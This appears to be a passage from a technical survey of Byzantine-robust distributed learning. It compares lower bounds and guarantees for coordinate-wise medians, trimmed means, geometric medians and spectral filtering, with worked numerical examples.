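Zhu and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and require only that the covariance has spectral norm at most σ². This enlarges the class of distributions, so the lower bound on the error cannot decrease. Their proof again compares two distributions, but these differ by a rare large value.

Let r = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), which is slightly more than α/n. Under one distribution, every data point is zero. Under the other, a point is zero with probability 1 − r, and otherwise it equals

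(σ/3)√((1 − r)/r)

in some fixed direction. The variance of this second distribution is (σ²/9)(1 − r)², safely below σ². Its mean is (σ/3)√(r(1 − r)), or about (σ/3)√(α/n).

A machine with n points from the second distribution holds at least one large value with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals α by the choice of r. (The paper mistakenly prints this probability as (1 − r)ⁿ.) Suppose about a fraction α of the machines report a large value and the rest report only zeros. Every machine may be honest, and some happened to draw the rare value, or the true mean may be zero and the machines reporting large values may be Byzantine, with datasets invented to match. The messages have the same distribution in both cases, but the server should keep the outlying vectors in the first, where they contain all the information about the mean, and discard them in the second.

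In the running example, the rare value is about 32 and occurs once in 9,500 points, so the mean is 0.0034. The variance condition does not require the division by 3. Without it, the rare value is 97 and the mean is 0.010, which forces an error of 0.005.

The square root of α can be derived by measuring distances in units of σ/√n, the standard deviation of an honest local average along one direction. With Gaussian data, the false averages must lie a little over one unit away to be plausible, so a fraction α of them shifts the mean by about α. If we know only the variance, a fraction α of honest averages could lie as far as 1/√α units away, where they would account for all of the variance, since α · (1/√α)² = 1. That shifts the mean by α/√α = √α. The ratio between the two lower bounds is about 1/√α, which is 3 when α is 0.1 and 10 when α is 0.01, so heavy tails make the most relative difference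 when few machines are Byzantine.

Combined with the sampling floor, this gives Zhu and colleagues' theorem: any protocol has a constant probability of an error of order

σ√(α/n + d/(nm)).

Again the part involving α does not depend on d, but only if the noise is measured by the spectral norm of its covariance. In this construction all the noise lies along one direction, so the trace of the covariance equals its spectral norm. Assuming only that the trace is at most V² therefore gives a lower bound on the error of order V√(α/n). For noise spread evenly over all directions, V = σ√d, and this bound becomes σ√(αd/n). The extra √d cannot be avoided under the trace assumption alone, because the server has to allow for all the noise being in one direction.

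### How the number of finite moments links the two rates

Between Gaussian data and data with nothing more than a variance lie distributions with three finite moments, or four, or ten. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, work out the whole range in one dimension. They assume that the v-th central moment is bounded, which in the present notation means E|z − μ|^v ≤ σ^v. Leaving aside their privacy constraints, the corruption part of the minimax error is, up to logarithmic factors,

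σ · max((α/n)^(1 − 1/v), α/√n).

With v = 2 this is σ√(α/n), and as v grows it tends to the Gaussian σα/√n.

The term α/√n comes from a pair of Gaussians, as before. The other term comes from a version of the rare-value construction where the value appears with probability α/n and is as large as the moment condition allows, about σ(n/(2α))^(1/v). In the running example, this value is 71 for v = 2 but only 8 for v = 4. Its frequency is the same in both cases, so its contribution to the mean shrinks in proportion to its size.

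| Finite moments v | Rare-value term, running example | Gaussian term, running example | The rare-value term is larger when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0032 | always |
| 2.5 | 0.0040 | 0.0032 | α < 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0032 | α < 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.0032 | α < 0.001 |

For any v above 2, the rare-value term is larger when α is below n^(1 − v/2). Ng and colleagues describe this switch as the first of its kind in the literature. It happens because each machine holds a batch of data. Averaging n points makes most of the honest local averages look Gaussian, so the heavy tails show up only in the occasional machine with an extreme value. If each machine holds a single point, there is no averaging, and the added error is σα^(1 − 1/v) for every α.

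The formula is also consistent with Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the coordinate-wise median, which assumes bounded skewness (roughly v = 3) and, omitting d, has the form α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n. With three moments, the rare-value term exceeds α/√n only when α is below 1/√n. It is then smaller than 1/n, so the otherwise puzzling 1/n term in their guarantee covers it.

Ng and colleagues' lower bound extends to d dimensions, since the adversary can attack along a single direction. But their matching estimator is one-dimensional, so for values of v other than 2, their result doesn't establish how the attainable corruption term behaves when d is large.

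They also allow machines to hold different numbers of points. For one-dimensional Gaussian data, the rate then depends, up to logarithmic factors, only on the most informative group of machines with similar amounts of data. Suppose a hundred hospitals hold 10,000 records each and a million phones hold one record each, so that both groups have the same total, with σ = 1 and α = 0.1 for both. The hospitals alone allow an error of order 0.001 and the phones alone an error of order 0.1, because the corruption term depends on how much data each message is based on. Adding the phones' data to the hospitals' therefore does not improve the rate.

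### Combining the two floors

The adversary can either behave honestly or attack, so any method's worst-case error is at least the larger of the two floors. The larger of two positive numbers is at least half their sum, which is why papers write the combined bound as a sum. For Gaussian data it is of order

σ(α/√n + √(d/(nm))),

and this completes Yin and colleagues' Observation 1. With bounded covariance, α/√n becomes √(α/n), and the sum is of the same order as Zhu and colleagues' formula with both terms under one root.

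Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, give a general lower bound on the error from contaminated data. Up to a constant, the error is at least the larger of the rate for clean data and the modulus of continuity. The modulus of continuity is the largest distance between two parameters whose distributions are within α/(1 − α) of each other in total variation. To apply the bound here, one treats each machine's dataset as a single observation.

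The rule does not exclude the possibility that the adversary could, in principle, exploit sampling noise and corruption together to force an error larger than either lower bound, for instance a term like ασ√(d/n). The result for Tukey's median excludes this for Gaussian means when m is large enough compared with d.

### When the corruption term matters

For Gaussian data, the corruption floor exceeds the sampling floor when ασ/√n > σ√(d/(nm)), which simplifies to

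α²m > d.

Which of the two terms is larger does not depend on n or σ. Giving every machine more data shrinks both terms at the same rate, but adding machines shrinks only the sampling term, so it can change which is larger.

Since α is below one half, α²m is less than m/4, so the condition requires more than four machines per parameter. With α = 0.1 it requires more than a hundred, so a model with a million parameters would need over a hundred million machines before the unavoidable error from corruption exceeded the unavoidable error from finite data. With bounded covariance the condition is weaker, αm > d, which means more Byzantine machines than parameters.

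| Setting (α = 0.1, σ = 1) | Sampling term | Corruption term, Gaussian | Corruption term, bounded covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example: d = 10,000, m = 100, n = 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Small model: d = 10, m = 10,000, n = 100 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Many phones: d = 10,000, m = 1,000,000, n = 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

These comparisons assume the noise is equal in every direction. If it isn't, d should be replaced by the ratio of the noise covariance's trace to its spectral norm. When most of the noise lies in a few directions, this ratio is small and corruption can matter much sooner, even with ten thousand parameters. In the earlier example with rapidly shrinking variances, the sampling term was only 0.004, but an adversary attacking along the noisiest direction can still force an error of 0.003 with Gaussian data or 0.01 with heavy tails.

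The same condition can be stated as a limit on the number of Byzantine machines. Chen and colleagues show that Tukey's median keeps the honest-data rate with up to about √(dm) Byzantine machines, whereas the coordinate-wise median, whose error includes the extra √d factor, keeps it only up to about √m. For the small model these limits are about 316 and 100. In the running example, the corruption floor would overtake the sampling floor only with 1,000 Byzantine machines, ten times the total number of machines. With the extra √d factor, it would do so with ten, the number the adversary has.

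## Guarantees for medians and trimmed means, and their extra factor of root d

With Gaussian noise, the unavoidable error from Byzantine machines is of order ασ/√n in any dimension. The simplest robust aggregators (coordinate-wise medians, trimmed means and geometric medians) allow an error about √d times larger. Simple attacks cause errors of this size, so a better proof cannot remove the factor. The published guarantees for the coordinate-wise aggregators also have an extra factor of √d in the sampling term, but that factor seems to come from the proofs.

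### The median theorem with d written out

A server using the coordinate-wise median handles each coordinate separately. It sorts the m numbers it has received for that coordinate and keeps the middle one. Yin and colleagues start with a single coordinate at a fixed w, where the honest machines' averages are roughly normal around the true value, with standard deviation σ/√n. With infinitely many honest machines and no Byzantine ones, the median would be almost exactly right. Three effects push it to a different quantile of the honest distribution:

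- The Byzantine machines can shift it by about α.
- With only (1 − α)m honest machines, chance can shift it by up to √(t/((1 − α)m)), except with probability 4e^(−2t).
- The honest averages are not exactly normal, which can shift it by up to 0.4748 S/√n. Here S bounds the absolute skewness, the mean of |x − E[x]|³ divided by the cube of the standard deviation.

Near the middle of a normal distribution, distance is roughly proportional to the shift in quantile. The error in this coordinate is therefore at most

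C · (σ/√n) · (α + √(t/((1 − α)m)) + 0.4748 S/√n),

where C is about 4 if the expression in the last bracket is at most one third.

Adding up the squared errors over all coordinates replaces σ with V, where V² is the bound on the trace of the gradient's covariance. To cover every w at once, Yin and colleagues apply the bound on a fine grid of about (nmL̂D)^d parameter vectors. D is the diameter of the parameter set, and L̂ is the root of the summed squares of the partial derivatives' smoothness constants. For the bound to hold at every grid point, t has to be d · log(1 + nmL̂D). The resulting gradient error Δ is of order

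V(α/√n + √(d log(nmL̂D)/(nm)) + S/n).

For noise with covariance σ²I, V = σ√d, and the bound becomes

σ(α√(d/n) + d√(log(nmL̂D)/(nm)) + S√d/n).

Both the corruption term and the sampling term are larger than the lower bounds by a factor of √d. The S√d/n term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. For exponential data, for example, the median of an average of n points lies about σ/(3n) below the mean. In the running example (d = 10,000, m = 100, n = 1,000, α = 0.1, σ = 1), this bias is 0.0003 per coordinate, or 0.03 in Euclidean norm over all coordinates, and adding machines does not reduce it.

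The theorem also has a demanding condition. The sum

α + √(d log(1 + nmL̂D)/((1 − α)m)) + 0.4748 S/√n

must be less than one half, so the number of machines has to exceed the number of parameters several times over. For mean estimation in the running example, with D = 1, L̂ is 100 and the middle term alone is 42. Meeting the condition with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 points per machine would take about two million machines.

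### The trimmed-mean theorem

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the βm largest and βm smallest numbers in each coordinate and averages the rest. The server has to choose β at least as large as α, so it needs an upper bound on the number of Byzantine machines, which the median does not. Yin and colleagues assume that each partial derivative is sub-exponential with scale v, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than an exponential distribution's. For Gaussian noise v = σ. Their bound is of order

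(vd/(½ − β)) · (β/√n + 1/√(nm)) · √log(nmL̂D).

The trimmed mean's error bound has no skewness term, which Yin and colleagues count as an advantage when each machine has little data. But both of its remaining terms have a factor of d, while the median's corruption term has a factor of √d.

One √d again comes from adding up the coordinates, and the other comes from the grid. The grid also affects the corruption term because any Byzantine number that survives trimming lies within the range of the honest numbers, so the proof bounds the damage by β times the largest honest deviation. At a single w, that deviation is about σ√(log m/n), but the proof's upper bound on it over the whole grid is about σ√(d log(nmL̂D)/n).

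The formula also omits terms that Yin and colleagues treat as higher-order. Tracking d through their proof shows that one of these terms is of order vβd^(3/2) log(nmL̂D)/n. It is larger than the corruption term in the formula unless n exceeds about 4d log(nmL̂D), or 640,000 points per machine in the running example. The theorem therefore supports using little data per machine only when d is small.

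### The geometric median of batch means

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had already proposed a method that treats each gradient as a whole vector. It uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to a given set of vectors. (Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary average.) In each round the server does the following:

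1. It divides the m machines into k batches of equal size, which stay the same throughout training.
2. It averages the gradients within each batch.
3. It computes the geometric median of the k batch averages and takes a gradient step with it.

This is plain averaging when k = 1 and the geometric median of the individual gradients when k = m. If q = αm machines are Byzantine, Chen, Su and Xu choose k slightly above 2q, so that most batches are free of them even if every Byzantine machine is in a different batch.

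Their analysis rests on a geometric fact. If all but a fraction a of the points lie within distance r of some centre, with a below one half, then the geometric median lies within

r · 2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a)

of that centre. Take the true gradient as the centre. A clean batch average uses N/k data points, so its distance from the true gradient is about σ√(dk/N). With k proportional to q, the final error is of order

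σ√(dq/N) = σ√(αd/n).

This bound is only as good as a single batch average, because the lemma uses only the clean averages' distance from the centre. The lemma would hold even if they all lay on the same side of the true gradient. Their errors actually point in different directions and largely cancel, which is why averaging more data helps, but the proof cannot use this cancellation.

In the running example, the server could form 25 batches of four machines. A clean batch average has an error of about 1.6, and up to 10 batches are corrupted, so a = 0.4 and the lemma guarantees an error of at most 9.5, three times that of one honest machine working alone. The theorem does not formally cover this case, since it requires each batch to hold more than about d log(N/k) data points, and a batch here holds only 4,000.

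Chen, Su and Xu say that the factor of √q may not be fundamental, and that the apparent penalty for using more batches may be an artefact of their proof.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table states the bounds for noise with covariance σ²I, leaving out constant factors. Here log stands for log(nmL̂D), and the trimmed mean uses β = α.

| Method | Corruption term | Sampling term | Additional term |
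|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, Yin and colleagues | ασ√(d/n) | σd√(log/(nm)) | Sσ√d/n |
| Trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues | ασd√(log/n) | σd√(log/(nm)) | higher-order terms |
| Geometric median of batch means, Chen, Su and Xu | σ√(αd/n) | σ√(d/(nm)) | none |
| Lower bound for Gaussian data | ασ/√n | σ√(d/(nm)) | none |

If d is constant, the trimmed-mean bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and so does the median bound when n is at least of order m. Yin and colleagues call their results order-optimal in this sense, and they name high-dimensional limits as an important direction for future work.

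According to Su and Xu, the dependence on d is even worse than in the earlier result by Chen, Su and Xu, where the error is of order σ√(αd/n). This is true for the trimmed mean whenever αd is greater than one, which covers practically every case of interest. For the median, it depends on the sizes of α, d, m and n. The median's corruption term is smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of √α, but its sampling term is larger than that bound if d log(nmL̂D) exceeds αm. Since the median theorem requires m to be much larger than d, this happens mainly when α is small.

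### How a few machines can shift every coordinate

Upper bounds alone can't show that an aggregator is bad, since a better proof might tighten them. We also need to know how much error an attack actually causes.

With Gaussian data in one dimension, Byzantine machines that send huge values shift the median by about the unavoidable error, which at α = 0.1 is 0.14σ/√n, or 0.0044 in the running example. But the same ten machines can cause this shift in all 10,000 coordinates at once, which makes the Euclidean error √10,000 · 0.0044 = 0.44, a hundred times the unavoidable error. Adding machines does not reduce this error if α stays the same.

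The Byzantine vectors do not even need unusual values in any single coordinate. Suppose each of them exceeds the true mean by exactly σ/√n in every coordinate, which is one standard deviation. All its deviations are then positive, whereas about half of an honest vector's are negative. This is the earlier attack along a single hidden direction, with a displacement of 3.2 along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1). The coordinate-wise median does not use the vectors' projections onto that direction, so each Byzantine vector counts as much as an honest one in every coordinate. The plain average does slightly better against this attack, since ten such vectors among a hundred move it by only 0.1 · 3.2 = 0.32.

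The trimmed mean has the same weakness. Its output never falls when one of the inputs rises, so the worst attack on a coordinate is again to send huge values. If β = α, trimming removes exactly the Byzantine values at the top, but it also removes the lowest αm honest values. The remaining values follow a normal distribution without its lowest ninth, so their mean is 0.21 standard deviations too high. Over all coordinates this adds up to an error of 0.67, which is larger than the median's.

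### The pull on a geometric median

The error of the geometric median also has an extra factor of √d, even though the median is not computed coordinate by coordinate. The unit vectors pointing from the geometric median to the received vectors add up to zero, unless it coincides with one of them. In effect, each machine pulls on the median with the same force, however far away its vector is. This limits the influence of a distant outlier, but it also makes the combined pull of the honest machines weak in high dimensions.

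To see why, place the candidate point a distance s from the true mean, in a direction u. Each honest vector lies about R = σ√(d/n) from the mean, in a direction almost perpendicular to u. Seen from the candidate point, it is at distance √(R² + s²), and only a fraction s/√(R² + s²) of its pull is directed back towards the mean. The rest is sideways and cancels out across machines. A Byzantine machine can direct its whole pull along u. The forces balance when

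(1 − α) · s/√(R² + s²) = α,

which gives

s = ασ√(d/n)/√(1 − 2α).

In the running example, R is 3.2 and s is 0.35. The Byzantine vectors only have to lie further along u than the geometric median does, so again they need not be far away, and R = 3.2 is enough.

| Aggregator | Shift caused by corruption at α = 0.1 | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.14σ√(d/n) | 0.44 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, β = α | 0.21σ√(d/n) | 0.67 |
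| Geometric median, no batches | 0.11σ√(d/n) | 0.35 |
| Lower bound for any method | 0.14σ/√n | 0.0044 |

These shifts are calculated in the limit of many machines, so they exclude sampling error. They occur even at a single fixed w and with Gaussian noise, the most favourable case, so the extra √d on the corruption term comes from the aggregators themselves. To avoid it, the server must examine the vectors along many directions, as spectral filtering does.

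The same calculation suggests that batching makes the geometric median worse for Gaussian noise. With 25 batches of four, the clean batch averages are closer to the mean (R = 1.6), but ten Byzantine machines can corrupt 40% of the batches, which raises the shift from 0.35 to 1.4. This supports Chen, Su and Xu's suspicion that their proof does not capture the true effect of the number of batches. Batching can still help when the noise is skewed or heavy-tailed, because averages over several machines are closer to Gaussian.

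### Lower bounds when only the covariance is bounded

With heavy-tailed data the loss can be larger. Zhu and colleagues state that the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have a worst-case error of at least order σ√(αd/n) when the only assumption is that the covariance has spectral norm at most σ². This is √d times the universal lower bound of σ√(α/n). They don't prove the claim themselves, but cite Jacob Steinhardt's 2019 lecture notes and a 2016 paper on robust mean estimation by Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala.

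For the trimmed mean, a short argument confirms the claim. It draws each coordinate of a data point independently from the distribution in Zhu and colleagues' universal lower bound. The coordinate takes a large value with probability α/(2n) and is zero otherwise, with the large value chosen so that the variance is σ². In a typical coordinate, about α/2 of the machines then have a nonzero average. A trimmed mean with β = α discards all these nonzero averages and returns zero, but the true mean is about σ√(α/(2n)). Over d coordinates the error is σ√(αd/(2n)), or 0.71 in the running example. This error occurs even if every machine is honest.

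The median does even worse. It returns zero as long as fewer than half the machines have a nonzero average, so the large value can be more common. If that value appears with probability 1/(2n), about 39% of the machines have a nonzero average in a given coordinate, and the median's error is about σ√(d/(2n)). In the running example this is 2.2, seven times the plain average's error on the same honest data. The median's error does not depend on α and does not shrink as the number of machines grows.

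In their comparison of protocols, Zhu and colleagues list the median's rate for gradients with bounded covariance as √(αd/n + d²/(nm)), up to logarithms. With α = 0 this rate goes to zero as m grows, but the error in this example does not, so the rate needs a further condition, such as Yin and colleagues' limit on skewness. Yin and colleagues' theorem is consistent with the example. The absolute skewness here is about √(2n), so the S/n term in their bound is of order 1/√n, which is large enough to cover the error.

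The rare-value construction does not work against the geometric median. When d is large, all the honest vectors it produces lie at about the same distance from the mean, so the unit vectors pointing from the mean to them nearly sum to zero, and the geometric median is close to the plain average. Adding Byzantine machines then shifts it by about ασ√(d/n), as with Gaussian noise. These calculations establish the extra √d for the geometric median but not the √α, and Zhu and colleagues' bound looks too strong for it when α is small.

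### Whether the extra factor on the sampling term is real

The sampling term in both of Yin and colleagues' gradient descent theorems is of order σd/√(nm), up to logarithmic factors, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √d. The evidence suggests that this extra factor comes from the proof, specifically from the grid used to make the guarantee hold at every w.

In the running example with D = 1, the grid has about 10^70,000 points. The proof adds up the failure probabilities at all of them, so each has to be smaller than one in 10^70,000. With 90 honest machines no such guarantee is possible, because the chance that all 90 are above the true value in a given coordinate is about one in 10^27. This is also why the theorem needs so many machines.

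At a single w, the median's error has no extra √d if the data are Gaussian and every machine is honest. The median of many local averages then has a standard error about 1.25 times that of their mean, so its total error in the running example is 0.40 instead of 0.32.

For mean estimation, this holds at every w. An honest machine's gradient is w minus its local average, so the coordinate-wise median of the gradients is w minus the median of the local averages. Changing w moves the estimate and the true gradient by the same amount, so the error stays at 0.40 everywhere. The theorem's sampling term would be 127 before multiplying by its constant factor. At least in this case, the extra √d comes entirely from looseness in the proof.

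Yin and colleagues' method with a single round of communication offers further evidence. Each machine minimises the loss on its own data and sends the solution, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the solutions. Since the server computes only one median per coordinate, the proof does not need a grid. For quadratic losses, the error is at most a constant times

(σ̃/√n) · (α + √(log(nmd)/(2m(1 − α))) + C̃/√n),

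where σ̃ plays the same role as V and equals σ√d for mean estimation. The sampling term is then of order σ√(d log(nmd)/(nm)), so the extra √d has become a logarithm. The corruption term is still ασ√(d/n), as it must be for a coordinate-wise median.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because C̃ can itself depend strongly on d. C̃ measures how far a machine's solution is from being normally distributed. In mean estimation, the solution is the local average, and 0.4748 S can replace C̃. But for linear regression with Gaussian features and σ = 1, the explicit formula in Yin and colleagues' appendix grows at least like d². The theorem requires C̃/√n to be below one half, so n must be at least of order d⁴. With ten parameters, that means more than 100,000 points per machine.

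Zhu and colleagues trace the extra factor to the way a bound depends on the allowed probability of failure δ. A bound of the form

σ√((d + log(1/δ))/(nm))

changes little when a grid forces log(1/δ) up to about d log(nmL̂D), because the d that was already there is only added to it. A bound of the form

σ√(d log(1/δ)/(nm))

multiplies the two, which gives d² under the root. In the running example, the first formula gives 1.3 and the second 127. The coordinate-wise proof produces the second kind, because it allows for every coordinate having its worst error at the same time. Zhu and colleagues find the same extra √d in their basic analysis of spectral filtering, a very different aggregator, and remove it by using a bound of the first kind.

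Splitting the data so that each round uses a fresh part does not obviously solve the problem. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) splits each machine's data this way while training separate models for several groups of machines. Its theorem for the median still has a condition containing √(d log(1 + NL̂D)), where N counts only the honest machines' data. The condition also requires 4α/p to be below one half, where p is the smallest group's share of the machines, because the adversary can concentrate its attack on that group. With four equal groups, at most 3% of all machines can be Byzantine. Splitting would make the gradients in a new round independent of the current w if nobody had seen the new data, but an adversary that knows all the data from the start can use its early messages to steer w towards places where later gradients will be inaccurate.

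Neither Yin and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound with the extra √d on the sampling term. If the median does have this error for some loss function, that function's gradient noise must vary considerably with w. Otherwise the error would be about the same at every w, as in mean estimation, and a guarantee at one w would nearly suffice for all.

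## Guarantees for spectral filtering, which nearly reaches the lower bound

Spectral filtering avoids the factor of √d in the corruption term, and a server can run it in polynomial time. The server finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most, gives less weight to the vectors that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has an unusually large variance. The corruption term is then of order σ√(α/n), which no method can improve on if the honest data are only known to have bounded covariance. For Gaussian data, efficient methods come within a small logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

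### Why a shifted mean shows up as extra variance

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the server doesn't have to find every Byzantine vector. Byzantine vectors scattered in random directions largely cancel out, so only those that pull the average in the same direction matter, and these increase the variance in that direction.

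Suppose the Byzantine vectors move the average of all m vectors by δ. They make up only a fraction α of the total, so on average they must lie δ/α away from the honest vectors in that direction. That adds about α(δ/α)² = δ²/α to the variance. More exactly, the variance along the line from the honest average to the Byzantine average is

(1 − α) · (honest variance) + α · (Byzantine variance) + (1 − α)δ²/α.

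None of these terms can be negative. If the server makes sure that no direction has a variance above Cσ²/n, for some constant C, then

δ ≤ σ√(Cα/((1 − α)n)).

This bound does not contain d. In the running example (d = 10,000, m = 100, n = 1,000, α = 0.1, σ = 1), the bound is 0.015 when C = 2.

In the attack described earlier, ten machines exceed the true mean by σ/√n in every coordinate. Along the diagonal, they add 0.9 to the variance, while the honest noise has a variance of 0.001. The server doesn't need to know this direction in advance, because the direction of largest variance is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard algorithms compute efficiently.

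### The filter on a small example

Zhu and colleagues give a simple version of the filter. Every vector starts with the same weight, and the server then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the weighted average of the vectors and their weighted covariance matrix.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance. If that variance is below a threshold, stop and return the weighted average.
3. Give each vector a score, the square of its distance from the weighted average along v.
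4. Multiply each vector's weight by 1 − (its score)/(the largest score), and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose there are 40 machines, eight of them Byzantine, and 16 parameters. Every vector, honest or false, has 16 entries, each +1 or −1, so its length is 4. The 32 honest vectors are the rows of a Hadamard matrix (a square table of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows) and the negatives of those rows. Their average equals the true mean, zero, and their variance is exactly 1 in every direction. The Byzantine machines all send the same vector b, chosen to agree with half of the honest vectors in ten entries and with the other half in six.

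The plain average is 0.2b, which has length 0.8. The variance is 3.36 along b and 0.8 in every perpendicular direction, so the server finds v = b/4. Because 3.36 exceeds the threshold of 2, the server then computes the scores.

| Vectors | Position along v | Score | Share of weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Byzantine | 4 | 10.24 | 0% |
| 16 honest | 1 | 0.04 | 99.6% |
| 16 honest | −1 | 3.24 | 68.4% |

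The weighted average now has length 0.19. The largest variance is 1, so the server stops. The remaining error comes from the honest weight that the filter removed, mostly from one side.

On the same 40 vectors, the geometric median has an error of 1.1 and the trimmed mean (with β = α) has an error of 1.3. The coordinate-wise median has an error of 4, because the honest entries in each coordinate are split 16 to 16 and the eight Byzantine entries determine the median. This is an extreme case, since the entries take only two values.

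The filter always removes some honest weight, but it removes more Byzantine weight. It lowers weights in proportion to the scores, and when the largest variance is well above the honest variance, the Byzantine vectors account for more than half of the total score. In the example, the Byzantine vectors lose 8 units and the honest vectors lose 5.1. The honest vectors therefore lose at most αm units in total, and by the variance argument, removing a fraction α of them moves their average by at most order σ√(α/n). At least one vector loses all its weight in every pass, so the filter stops after at most m passes.

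The threshold of 2 works for this example, but the proofs need a much larger one. With an allowed failure probability of 0.1, the formula in Zhu and colleagues' basic theorem gives a threshold of about 50, and the filter would return the plain average.

Other versions differ mainly in the fourth step. The filter in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) discards every vector whose position along v is too extreme for the assumed distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a version that discards vectors at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. A different early method, by Lai, Rao and Vempala, removes extreme outliers, after which at least half of the directions must have nearly normal variance. It uses the plain average in those directions and repeats the procedure on the rest, which increases the error by a factor of √log d.

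### When there are more parameters than machines

The argument so far assumes that the honest vectors have a sample variance of about σ²/n in every direction. Their distribution does have this variance, but the variance in a small sample can be very different. In the running example, the variances of an honest vector's 10,000 coordinates add up to 10. A hundred vectors vary in at most 99 directions, so the same total is spread over only those directions, with an average of about 0.1 in each instead of 0.001.

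For Gaussian noise, the largest variance in a sample of m honest vectors is about

(σ²/n) · (1 + √(d/m))²,

or 0.12 in the running example. The server has to set its threshold at least that high, or it will start removing honest vectors for no reason. This gives the adversary more room. The diagonal attack still stands out, but a weaker version that shifts the average by 0.12 does not.

| Machines (d = 10,000, n = 1,000, α = 0.1) | Largest honest variance | Shift the adversary can hide | Sampling term | Shift of the coordinate-wise median |
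|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.44 |

The hidden shift is of order √α · (σ/√n + σ√(d/N)). The part that contains d is √α times the sampling term, so it does not change the order of the total error. With only a hundred machines, the filter reduces the damage by a factor of about four compared with the median, rather than the factor of √d = 100 expected from the rates. The the full advantage appears only when there are more machines than parameters.

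### Su and Xu's guarantee

Su and Xu turn robust mean estimation of this kind into a guarantee for gradient descent. With q = αm Byzantine machines, and treating σ as a constant, they show that up to constant factors the error after T rounds is at most

(1 − λ²/(16L²))ᵀ ‖w₀ − w*‖ + √(q/N) + √(d/N).

Since q/N = α/n, the last two terms are the corruption and sampling terms of the lower bound for bounded covariance. If q is at most of order d, the sampling term dominates and the rate is optimal. In the running example, √(q/N) is 0.01 and √(d/N) is 0.32. The earlier bound for the geometric median of batch means, √(dq/N), is 1.

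When q is much larger than d, the corruption term dominates and the rate may no longer be optimal. For Gaussian data, the rate exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/√α. Su and Xu leave the optimal rate in this case open.

The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- The population loss is smooth and strongly convex, with λ at least 1.
- At w*, the gradient of a single data point is sub-exponential in every direction.
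- As w moves away from w*, the change in the gradient noise, divided by the distance moved, is also sub-exponential.
- At most a quarter of the machines are Byzantine, and the server knows an upper bound on their number.
- The total number of data points N is at least a constant times d² log⁸(Nd).

The last condition is by far the most demanding. The running example has 100,000 data points, but d² alone is 100 million, and the logarithmic factor, taken literally, multiplies that by 3 × 10¹⁰.

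Su and Xu use a filter by Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant that scores each vector by how badly a weighted average of many other vectors approximates it along the worst direction. The scores do not depend on the overall average, which the Byzantine vectors may have shifted. Su and Xu prove that the filter's error is at most about 230√α times the honest standard deviation in the noisiest direction. For the running example, this bound is 25, eight times the error of one honest machine working alone, so it is much more informative about how the error scales than about its size.

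### The cost of reusing the same data

The condition N ≥ d² comes from requiring the guarantee to hold at every w at once. Su and Xu show why with linear regression. Suppose a machine holds a single data point with Gaussian features x. Apart from the noise in the response, its gradient differs from the true gradient by

(xxᵀ − I)(w − w*).

At a w chosen without looking at the data, this vector has length about √d · ‖w − w*‖, but the length grows to about d · ‖w − w*‖ when w − w* is parallel to x. A guarantee that holds at every w has to cover this case for every machine. The effect on the honest spread is of order d/√N, which is small only if N exceeds d². Su and Xu note that N ≥ d would be enough if the change in the gradient noise were sub-Gaussian instead of sub-exponential.

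The proof also needed a new matrix inequality. If A is the d × m matrix whose columns are the honest machines' deviations, the largest sample variance is ‖A‖²/m, where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm. The proof therefore has to bound ‖A‖ at every point of a fine grid of parameter vectors. The grid is so large that the failure probability at each point must be of order e^(−d). At that probability, the available inequalities for sub-exponential columns of unit scale gave bounds of √(md) + d or √m + d^(3/2). Su and Xu prove a bound of √m + d log³ d and show that it is tight up to logarithms.

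The final error does not depend directly on this inequality. At w*, an older inequality already gives an honest spread of 1/√n + √(d/N), and the proof needs no grid there because w* doesn't depend on the data. The new inequality controls how fast the spread grows as w moves away from w*, and gradient descent converges as long as this growth is slow enough. For fixed α and ignoring logarithms, the older bounds would require N of order md (that is, n of order d) or d³, and the new bound requires d². But the logarithms are large in practice. At d = 10,000, log³ d is about 780, so the new bound on ‖A‖ is smaller than √(md) + d only for very large m.

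### Zhu and colleagues' bounds

Zhu and colleagues assume only bounded covariance, a parameter set of diameter D, and a loss that is L-smooth for every data point. Their Theorem 3.1 covers the filter described above and a similar method called *no-regret*, which reduces weights more gently and limits how much weight any one vector can have. For strongly convex losses, all versions of both methods have a corruption term of order σ√(α/n), but their sampling terms differ.

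| Method | Sampling term, without constants | Running example, D = L = 1 | Largest α tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, basic threshold | σ√(d² log(1 + nmDL)/(nm)) | 107 | 1/2 |
| No-regret, basic threshold | σ√(d² log(1 + nmDL)/(nm)) | 107 | 1/3 |
| Either method, lower threshold | σ√(d(log d + log(1 + nmDL))/(nm)) | 1.4 | unknown |
| Either method, with random buckets | σ√(d log(1 + nmDL)/(nm)) | 1.07 | unknown |
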